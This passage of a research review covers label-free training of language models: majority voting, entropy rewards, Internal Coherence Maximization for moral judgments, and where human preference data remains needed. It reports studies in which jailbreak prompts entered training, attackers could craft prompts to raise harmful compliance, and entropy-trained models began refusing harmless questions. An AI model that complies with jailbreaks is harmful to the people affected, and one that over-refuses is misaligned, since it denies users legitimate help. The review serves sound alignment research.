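This suggests that voting could help answer factual questions about people's views on contested subjects. For example, agreement between samples might be useful evidence about "What percentage of Americans want higher taxes?", which has one answer for everyone, unlike "Should the government raise taxes?" Grief-Albert and colleagues didn't test this.

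Prompting a model for other views doesn't always recover those it lost in training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) deliberately trained models on one-sided data. This narrowed both the views they gave by default and their ability to express others when prompted. The experiment isolates the effect of a one-sided signal, whereas commercial training usually combines many objectives.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training reduced the match with human behaviour across model families and sizes. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often, so the reduction can't be explained only by models giving their usual answer more consistently.

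Other results are mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that post-training brought OLMo-2-7B closer to the opinions in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other datasets. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how varied models' arguments about values were before and after alignment training, based on how well the text of the arguments compresses. For most models, variety fell slightly or stayed about the same. This method does not measure how many people would agree with each argument.

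Labels don't necessarily protect minority views either. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences learns a single score for each response, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how this can amplify majority opinion. In the 60–40 example, pooled labels would favour view A much as a vote does, though they would at least count real people's opinions.

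### Voting on harmful requests

Most people agree that a model should refuse to help with serious crimes, so safety training raises a different question. A vote might make refusals more common in a model that usually refuses and less common in one that usually complies.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested this on five small instruction-tuned models. They mixed AMC mathematics problems with jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and trained the models on majority votes for 250 steps. A separate safety model then judged the responses to jailbreak prompts left out of training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after training, with a separate run for each set of prompts.

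| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting amplifies whichever behaviour is already dominant. The results support this for models that mostly refused, but not for models that mostly complied. In the three cases where more than half of the initial responses were harmful, the harmful share rose in one, barely changed in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

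They attribute the strong shift towards refusal to the voting program, which used the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful responses vary more. If six samples comply with six different endings and four refuse with the same ending, refusal wins the vote. Scattered answers also lose the vote in mathematics, but there they scatter because of mistakes in reasoning rather than differences in wording. The improvement in safety therefore depended partly on how the program happened to score responses.

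Voting on mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful responses by no more than six points in 14 of 15 comparisons. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless prompts from a general instruction dataset, all five models became more likely to comply with jailbreaks. The rate for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 4% to 20%. They suggest that training on ordinary requests rewarded compliance in general. They also found that an attacker could design training prompts to make some models more harmful.

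Adding jailbreak prompts also lowered mathematics performance. Ordinary voting raised Llama-3-8B's score on AMC from 6.5% to 14.0%, but the model scored zero after training that included the Llama artifacts prompts. Some models began reusing stock phrases, such as saying that a problem was a classic and its answer was 0. This resembles the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw in mathematics, where a model learned to give the same answer to every question.

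### When confidence favours refusal

Confidence rewards can also improve safety. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first measured the entropy of four instruction-tuned models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. All four were more confident (had lower entropy) when they refused. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones.

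They then trained the models with GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset, using negative average entropy as the only reward. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts each model resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. The preference-trained versions used labelled comparisons between responses.

| Model | Before training | Preference training | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
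| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.3 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 95.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 84.7 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 |

Two controls make it likely that the entropy signal caused the improvement. With random rewards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted 85.2% of attacks, almost the same as before training. With the reward reversed to favour high entropy, it resisted only 72.1%. With the normal reward, scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning mostly held steady or rose slightly.

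This is strong evidence against the broad claim that intrinsic rewards work for reasoning but not for values. It fits the narrower claim that they work when a model is already more confident in the desired behaviour. Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to earlier alignment training, which repeatedly trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The entropy reward needed no new labels, but it relied on behaviour that developers had already trained into the models. A base model without that training might be as confident when complying as when refusing.

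The reward also cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that looks similar. As training continued, the models occasionally refused harmless questions. With a very weak drift penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and 3.7 on a coding test. Shen and colleagues recommend stopping early or using a stronger penalty, but finding the right setting requires checking how the model responds to requests it should answer.

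## Can shared moral judgments be drawn out without labels?

Shared moral judgments can probably be drawn out without human labels, at least where most people agree. A method that searches for labels that fit together has recovered everyday moral verdicts from language models, often as accurately as training on human labels does. This is the strongest evidence against a simple split between reasoning and values. But the method can't find a preference that the data gives no evidence of, and related methods have sorted statements by political leaning when the prompt was about which were true.

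Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They start from the idea that a base model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from text. If so, training only has to get the model to use the right concept, which researchers call elicitation.

### Labels that predict one another

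ICM turns every task into a list of claims to label true or false. Wen and colleagues illustrate it with four:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check code, and hacking them means passing them without doing the task.)

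ICM searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. To calculate it, ICM hides one label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the log-probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the results:

P(D) = Σ ln p(label of claim i | claim i, all other claims and their labels)

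I(D) counts contradictions. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4 both be true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

The table scores four ways of labelling the claims. The probabilities are invented, and each applies to all four labels in its row.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
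| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row matches the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second reverses every label but is just as consistent, and it scores lower only because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means. The third scores badly because it applies one standard to lying and the opposite standard to code.

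The last row has the best score even though it contradicts itself twice (the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders). With α at 50, removing a contradiction is worth no more than raising the probability of one label from about 0.865 to 0.90. The penalty is too weak to prevent contradictions by itself, so ICM also repairs them directly. This step matters a lot for comparisons between two responses. When Wen and colleagues left out logical consistency on such a task, the labels almost always ended up identical.

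### The search

The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so ICM can't try them all. It builds up a good set step by step:

1. ICM picks a few claims, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to those that already have labels. It can also return to an earlier claim.
3. The model reads the labelled claims, and ICM gives the new claim whichever label the model finds more likely.
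4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM compares the consistent ways of labelling both claims and keeps the best.
5. If the total score has risen, ICM keeps the change. If the score has changed by Δ ≤ 0, ICM keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell only moderately.

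Once the claims have labels, the model can train on them as if people had written the labels, or use them as examples in its prompt.

### How coherence differs from confidence

A confidence reward scores one response at a time. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 60% when it sees a claim by itself. Rewarding confidence would push that towards 100%. If the model sees the same claim alongside 100 labelled ones, the probability of "true" might drop to 10%, and ICM would then label the claim false. Majority voting compares several answers to the same question, whereas ICM compares labels across different questions.

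The rewards in earlier sections usually come from the policy's current outputs, so the policy can raise its reward by making those outputs more uniform. ICM instead finishes its labels before the main training starts. A reward model trained on those labels can still have weaknesses for a policy to exploit, but the policy can't change the labels by making its outputs more uniform.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define coherence as the joint probability of all the labels, which the model calculates one label at a time, each given those before it. They argue that pretraining supplies the missing supervision. They prove that, among methods that penalize complicated labellings, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring complexity with the model that most closely matches the process that produces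 the true labels. A pretrained language model is usually the closest match available.

This could explain why shared moral judgments are easier to recover than individual values. Many of the people who wrote the pretraining text would agree with the annotators that needless cruelty is wrong, so the model's expectations and the true labels come from similar sources. The same text is a poor guide to one person's religious or economic views. But the theorem assumes some labelled examples, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about training without any labels.

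ICM's score also differs from theirs in that it can be the same for two labellings to which the model assigns very different probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to two claims both being false and 2% to both being true. Given either label, it can predict the other with certainty, so P(D) is 0, the highest possible value, for both labellings. The joint log-probability, by contrast, is −0.02 for "both false" and −3.9 for "both true".

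Qiu and colleagues connect this to an old debate in moral philosophy. John Rawls described "reflective equilibrium", in which a person revises general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Critics worry that this is circular because the beliefs support only one another. ICM has the same weakness, because a set of labels can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong.

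### Truthfulness, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. TruthfulQA consists of answers to questions that people often get wrong. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. The first column of results is for a Llama base model without additional training or examples. The other columns are for the same model after training on labels from different sources.

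| Task | Untrained | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (Llama 3.1 70B) | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the true labels. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels by 2.5 points. Each of those human labels came from a single annotator, while the test labels came from a majority vote among four. One person's judgment is an imperfect predictor of the majority's, so it was possible for ICM to do better than the human labels. Because the test measures agreement with the majority, the result is evidence about widely shared preferences.

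ICM can also be more accurate than human annotators. In one task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and ICM was right about 80% of the time.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), who include ICM co-author Fabien Roger, re-examined these results in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label came within a point of showing it several examples with true labels. A random label contains no information about which response is better, so the example must have helped by clarifying the task or its format.

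The best simple method tested has the model label some claims, puts those labels in the prompt for the next round, and fixes contradictions between them. Across the three tasks, it closed 83–100% of the gap between the untrained model and prompting with true labels. With fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Searching explicitly for labels that predict one another may therefore add little, although repeated labelling probably favours such labels too.

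They also found two problems with the original experiments. The first is that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA relied on the true labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city. The rule required all four to have the same label, so a model that recognized one as wrong would label the other three correctly too. This probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped only moderately without the rule.

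The second problem is reproducibility. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Without labels, nobody would have known when to stop the search. The team had confirmed their settings with ICM's developers, and other researchers told them of similar trouble.

The success of label-free methods may also depend on small training sets. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. Shrivastava and colleagues found that with about 30,000, training on true labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. They think larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They didn't test ICM itself at that scale.

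### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a general assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They started with 5,000 pairs of responses, each with a claim that one response was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other.

Pairs like these are too long to fit together in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues adapted the method. The base model first labels every pair, and where two labels conflict, the method keeps the one the model is more confident in. It then splits the data into several parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the others. It repeats this several times, so that each label again depends on the rest.

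Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on the kind of human labels Anthropic uses in its products.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

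The assistant trained without labels kept up on safety but fell behind in mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if label-free training worked for reasoning but not for values. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were more accurate for mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. People's judgments of helpfulness and harm are noisier, and a model's sense of what people generally prefer may be a good substitute.

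The result calls for caution because human judgments may still have shaped it. The judge was another reward model, one that Anthropic uses with Claude 4 Opus. If it learned from human preferences, as reward models usually do, then human labels still defined success. The base model may also have absorbed some human feedback indirectly if its pretraining text included conversations with earlier assistants. And people chose the standard of being helpful, harmless and honest.

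The reward models differed more than the assistants did. On RewardBench's labelled pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained with ICM was right about 79% of the time. On average, it was less accurate than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but it beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM reward model slightly outperformed even the one trained on 5,000 human labels. Human labels therefore seem to add more when the model trained on them is stronger, at least on tasks that people can judge well.

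Some accounts of this work cite a more favourable result from the first version of the paper. In that version, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The latest version reports the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment instead.

### Everyday moral judgments

Helpfulness and harmlessness are only partly moral concepts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested ICM on morality more directly in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B.

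The first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. A typical item asks whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, better than the chat versions of the same models. The chat versions did worse even when they saw many human-labeled examples, so learning the format of the task can't explain all of ICM's advantage.

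Fine-tuning on ICM's labels also worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. The comparison is imperfect because chat models were fine-tuned on the human labels and base models on ICM's labels.

The second test used 4,096 items from the ETHICS dataset, in four categories. In commonsense items, the model judges whether an action, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, was clearly wrong. In deontology items, it judges whether an excuse is reasonable, and in justice items, whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable. In utilitarian items, it judges which of two experiences is more pleasant. The table gives accuracy for the base model and ICM where the paper reports both.

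| Model | Commonsense | Deontology and justice | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 → 86 | about 58 → 80 | 52 → 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 → 96 | – | 49 → 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | under 80 → 94 | 76 → 82 |

The gains on commonsense morality are as large as many of the mathematics gains in earlier sections. Only models trained on human labels did better than ICM's raw labels, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

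Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But their example compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles and one in which he tires himself out enough to nap quietly. Choosing between them takes a fine sense of what people enjoy but little weighing of trade-offs.

Language models may also represent more about wellbeing than ICM recovered. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) extracted judgments about wellbeing from a language model's internal representations without fine-tuning it. Their accuracy was comparable to the 74.6% that BERT-large, an older model, reached after training on the ETHICS training set. ICM's 60% with two smaller models is therefore weak evidence that language models lack a concept of wellbeing.

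Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on Norm Bank, starting from 4,000 ICM labels. Its accuracy on new items was 71.3–75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with the human-supervised reward model. That is a surprisingly large margin for a reward model that was no more accurate, and they don't explain how they judged the comparisons. They left this experiment out of the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

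### Easy cases and leaked answers

These tests make moral judgment look more settled than it is. Several people labeled each scenario in ETHICS, and ambiguous scenarios were discarded using thresholds such as agreement among four annotators out of five. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce verdicts that nearly all the annotators accepted, but not how it handles a dilemma that split them three to two.

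The filter probably also makes ICM's task easier. If most people judge similar cases the same way, each label predicts the others well. Contested cases can support more than one coherent set of labels, and ICM cannot identify which one people would endorse.

"Nearly everyone" also refers to a narrow group, since the ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Indian annotators' majority verdicts on everyday scenarios matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, while Mistral-7B scored 96% on commonsense morality. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different items, but the model's higher score raises the possibility that it had been trained on some of the labels.

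ETHICS has been public since 2020, so its items could have leaked into the models' training data. Neither version of the paper reports a check for this, though one would be feasible for OLMo2, whose developers publish its training data. The two tests also aren't fully independent, because Norm Bank includes the commonsense items from ETHICS.

In discussing leakage in their tests, Wen and colleagues point out that the untrained models scored close to chance, that they had rewritten the tasks as true-or-false claims, and that the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment used data that wasn't in the model's pretraining text. The last argument is strong but applies only to that experiment. The first is weaker, because if an ordinary prompt can fail to bring out a model's knowledge, it can also fail to bring out memorized answers, and ICM might recover both.

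Leakage probably doesn't fully explain the results, because ICM also did well on data that wasn't in pretraining. But the exact scores on ETHICS and Norm Bank are less reliable than the general finding that base models have some grasp of common moral judgments.

### A human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same rights for everyone. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women", "poor people" and "people from North Korea". This gave 8,094 statements about the rights people have and another 8,094 about the rights they should have.

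The error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models, and 4.1% for ICM's labels. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret ICM's lower rate as a reduction in social bias, but the design of the test supports a weaker claim.

The paper lists as true 31 of the 38 statements about what rights people have and all 38 about what rights they should have. A model that always answered "true" would therefore be wrong 18% of the time on the first set and never on the second, for an average of about 9%. If the reported error rates also average the two sets, the chat models did slightly worse than that. ICM did better, so it must have labeled many of the false statements correctly. But it also had an advantage because it labels each statement in light of the others, and a long run of true statements makes "true" more likely for the next one, whichever group it describes.

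Some of the apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of the world rather than mistaken moral judgments. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing how the government treats them. Models made fewer errors when the statements used "should", which is consistent with this explanation.

ICM reduced errors least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. People's moral views differ widely on these subjects, so this may be further evidence that the method works best where people agree most.

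### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one experiment to make their method, ICM, fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. ICM then used Llama 3.1 70B to label the better poem in each pair, and its labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

They explain this in terms of salience, meaning how readily the model uses a concept for the task at hand. The model has many concepts of what makes a poem good, but mentioning the sun isn't one of them. Labels that favoured poems that mention the sun would be coherent, but so would labels that favoured poems that mention the moon or poems that rhyme. The unlabelled poems don't indicate which standard this reader uses.

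This test shows what information has to come from the person. No label-free method could have passed it, so the result isn't a criticism of ICM in particular. The individual-values test was less extreme because the model could first read some of each respondent's statements, but rewarding confidence still didn't help.

### Political leaning in place of truth

With the poems, the model had no reason to settle on the right concept, but a model can also settle on the wrong one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reported that earlier label-free methods seemed to pick up whatever feature was most prominent in a model's internal activations, whether or not it was related to truth. The paper also proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the consistency requirement of one leading method. Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability to ICM partly to address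 this problem.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model's own labels from one round serve as examples in the next. They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Bootstrapped prompting was their closest substitute for ICM, which they didn't run. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it often gives labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

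Canavan and colleagues ran one of their tests on LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about either the statements' correctness or their political leaning.

When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it asked about factual correctness, the labels still matched leaning better for all methods except a group that combined many probes.

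The model's size may have contributed to this. An eight-billion-parameter model often can't determine whether a politician's claim about a budget or a vote is correct, but it can usually identify which side the claim comes from. Political leaning would then be the easier pattern to find. A larger model might do better, though label-free methods are supposed to be most useful on questions near the limit of what models and people can answer.

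### Certainty about contested claims

The other test was whether the methods give less certain answers when a question has no objectively right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims about how things ought to be, some typically liberal and some typically conservative. This time they used Llama 3.1 70B.

For the prompting methods, each claim's truth score is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

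relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and politics. The value approaches 1 if only the mathematics scores vary much. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every label-free method scored below 0.6. When the two sets have the same average, a value of 0.6 means that the mathematics scores have a standard deviation only about 22% larger than the political ones. Some of these methods were good at mathematics, with more than an 80% chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, but their political scores varied nearly as much as their mathematics scores.

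The measure can also be low because a method gives all the mathematics high scores and all the politics low ones. The gap between the averages increases Var(X), which lowers the result. Canavan and colleagues found that one of the probes had mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. This partly results from the artificial mixture and is weak evidence of overconfidence.

Bootstrapped prompting treated political claims like factual ones. In a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues report that the method ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

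Labelling every liberal claim "true" and every conservative claim "false" is very coherent, because a model that has seen several of these labels can easily predict the rest. Reversing every label would be just as coherent, so the model's initial leaning determines which set it chooses. The ETHICS results avoid this difficulty because the dataset excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed, which was possible only because people had already labelled them.

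## Where is human preference data still needed?

Human preference data is still needed most where the right answer depends on what particular people want. Elsewhere, AI systems can do much of the labelling, but people still have to choose the standard and check the result. Human input does four jobs, which are easy to see in an assistant that answers medical questions:

- naming the target, such as answers that are accurate and considerate
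- saying what a particular person or group wants, such as whether a patient wants to hear survival statistics
- setting the balance between goods that conflict, such as candour and caution when the news is bad
- checking whether the trained assistant does what its developers intended

Some human preference data is irreplaceable because only the people concerned have the information or the right to decide. In other cases, people are cheaper or more reliable than current models, but that could change.

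### Choosing the target

Label-free methods still depend on people to choose the criterion. Wen and colleagues trained their assistant without human labels, but they wrote its criterion, "more helpful, harmless, and honest", along with the consistency rules and the prompts. If they had written "more persuasive" instead, the same search might have found equally coherent labels for a very different assistant.

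An unsupervised probe may separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which. Canavan and colleagues used labelled data to identify the true group and to choose which layer of the model to read. Identifying the true group takes only one bit of information, so a few reliable labels could be enough for that step.

A model could draft the criterion, but someone would still have to decide whether to adopt it. Similarly, frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that in automated research, AI systems can work on raising a score, but people have to decide which scores are worth raising.

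### Written principles and AI feedback

Once people have written down how they want a model to behave, an AI system can judge individual responses against that description. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model first revises its own responses and trains on the revisions. It then writes pairs of responses, and an AI evaluator picks the better one according to a written set of principles called the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the method is appealing because people mainly have to choose the principles instead of producing tens of thousands of labels.

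The evaluator compares a response with a stated standard instead of rewarding confidence or agreement, so it can reject a response that the policy was confident in.

People can also help write the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes constitutions learned from people's stated reasons and values. Researchers showed 51 people two constitutions and asked which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI behaviour for the US population. The two answers can differ, because someone may want a blunt assistant without thinking everyone should have one.

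AI feedback has done well in direct comparisons with human feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI and human feedback for summarization or helpful dialogue. The evaluators rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless.

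That experiment used equal numbers of human and AI labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared equal budgets instead. They estimated that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, while one that AI models both write and label costs one or two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys about 770 human comparisons or 98,000 AI ones. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, and a separate language model judged the results.

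On helpfulness, the AI data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. The best human dataset barely helped at $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best AI result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data did worse than AI data even at $13,000.

This doesn't show that AI systems choose better responses than people do, because the datasets differed in their responses as well as their labellers. Some of the human-labelled datasets used Reddit comments or summaries of Reddit posts, while a recent assistant model wrote the responses in the AI-labelled ones. A cleaner test would have people and an AI system label the same pairs. The judge could also favour the same kinds of responses as the AI labeller. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the researchers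 agreed with each other 80% of the time.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. This matters because collecting more labels, like majority voting, reduces random errors but not systematic ones. When Banerjee and colleagues had their AI labeller vote 32 times on each pair, 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched its own majority, but this figure measures only the labeller's consistency.

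A small set of careful human labels may therefore be most useful for finding the AI labeller's mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, people label a small set under a strict protocol, and language models label a much larger one. Developers train a reward model on the larger set, test it on the smaller one, and collect more labels for the kinds of examples it gets wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also combines a small human-labelled sample with many AI labels that may be biased.

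Simply pooling human and AI data may not work. When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, Llama-3.1-8B won 52–56% of summarization comparisons, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best AI data.

### What one person wants

Some information about an individual's preferences has to come from that person, but good methods can get more out of each answer.

Choices alone can be hard to interpret. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education. A standard preference model treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible reason, possibly including alphabetical order.

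In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a list of 4,096 numbers represents each option, so a standard model has to learn 4,096 weights for each person, which a few dozen choices can't determine. They therefore had a language model suggest reasons for choosing different options and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. The preference model then has ten weights to learn for each person.

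After each choice, the person can also see and correct what the system inferred, for example that they love emotional films. The system then finds the weights θ that minimize

prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the person's feedback. The coefficients λ and μ set how strongly the estimate is pulled towards zero and towards θ̄.

Corrections are valuable because correcting one statement can settle a whole preference at once, while identifying a person's preferences from choices between two options can take many choices. As a rough calculation, if a person can hold each of ten preferences at five levels, from wanting to avoid something to loving it, there are 5¹⁰ possible profiles, or about 9.8 million. Each choice can at best halve the number of candidates, so identifying any profile with certainty takes at least 24 choices,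 and more if people choose inconsistently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Using the named dimensions improved predictions of choices that the model hadn't seen, and people's edits improved the predictions further.

The saving depends on the list including what the person cares about. People could change their position on the dimensions they saw, but they couldn't add new ones. The method would probably fail for Wen and colleagues' imagined reader, who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, unless the language model happened to include mentions of the sun in its list.

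### Learning from disagreement

Preference data from a group is useful partly because it shows how many people hold each view. A single reward model can't represent this because it always ranks one response in a pair above the other. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

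The error is the average squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the total weight of the reward models that rank it higher. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, a single reward model has an error of at least 0.16, or (1 − 0.6)². The error falls to zero with two models if the one that ranks A higher has a weight of 0.6 and the one that ranks B higher has a weight of 0.4.

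A small number of reward models can be enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that an average error of ε can be reached with a number of models at most proportional to 1/ε. For example, the true reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators, weighted equally, would have an expected error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points or less.

The method doesn't need to know which annotator gave which answer, but without that information it can't determine which preferences the same people hold. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether answers should be blunt, and also on whether they should be brief. Those who like blunt answers may all like brief ones, or none of them may. The percentages are the same in both cases, so a perfectly calibrated set of reward models could combine preferences that no single annotator holds.

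The method still needs human labels, preferably many for each pair. If 60% of the population prefers one response and five people label the pair, most of them will choose the less popular response about 32% of the time.

Developers also have to decide how to use the trained models. They could show users several answers, match each user with one model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Calibration doesn't determine which of these is best.

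### Balancing goods that conflict

Suppose one answer to a patient scores 9 for candour and 3 for caution, while another scores 5 and 8. If candour has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w, the answers' total scores are 3 + 6w and 8 − 3w. The more candid answer scores higher if w is above about 0.56. An AI system can score the answers and calculate this threshold, but the scores don't determine what w should be.

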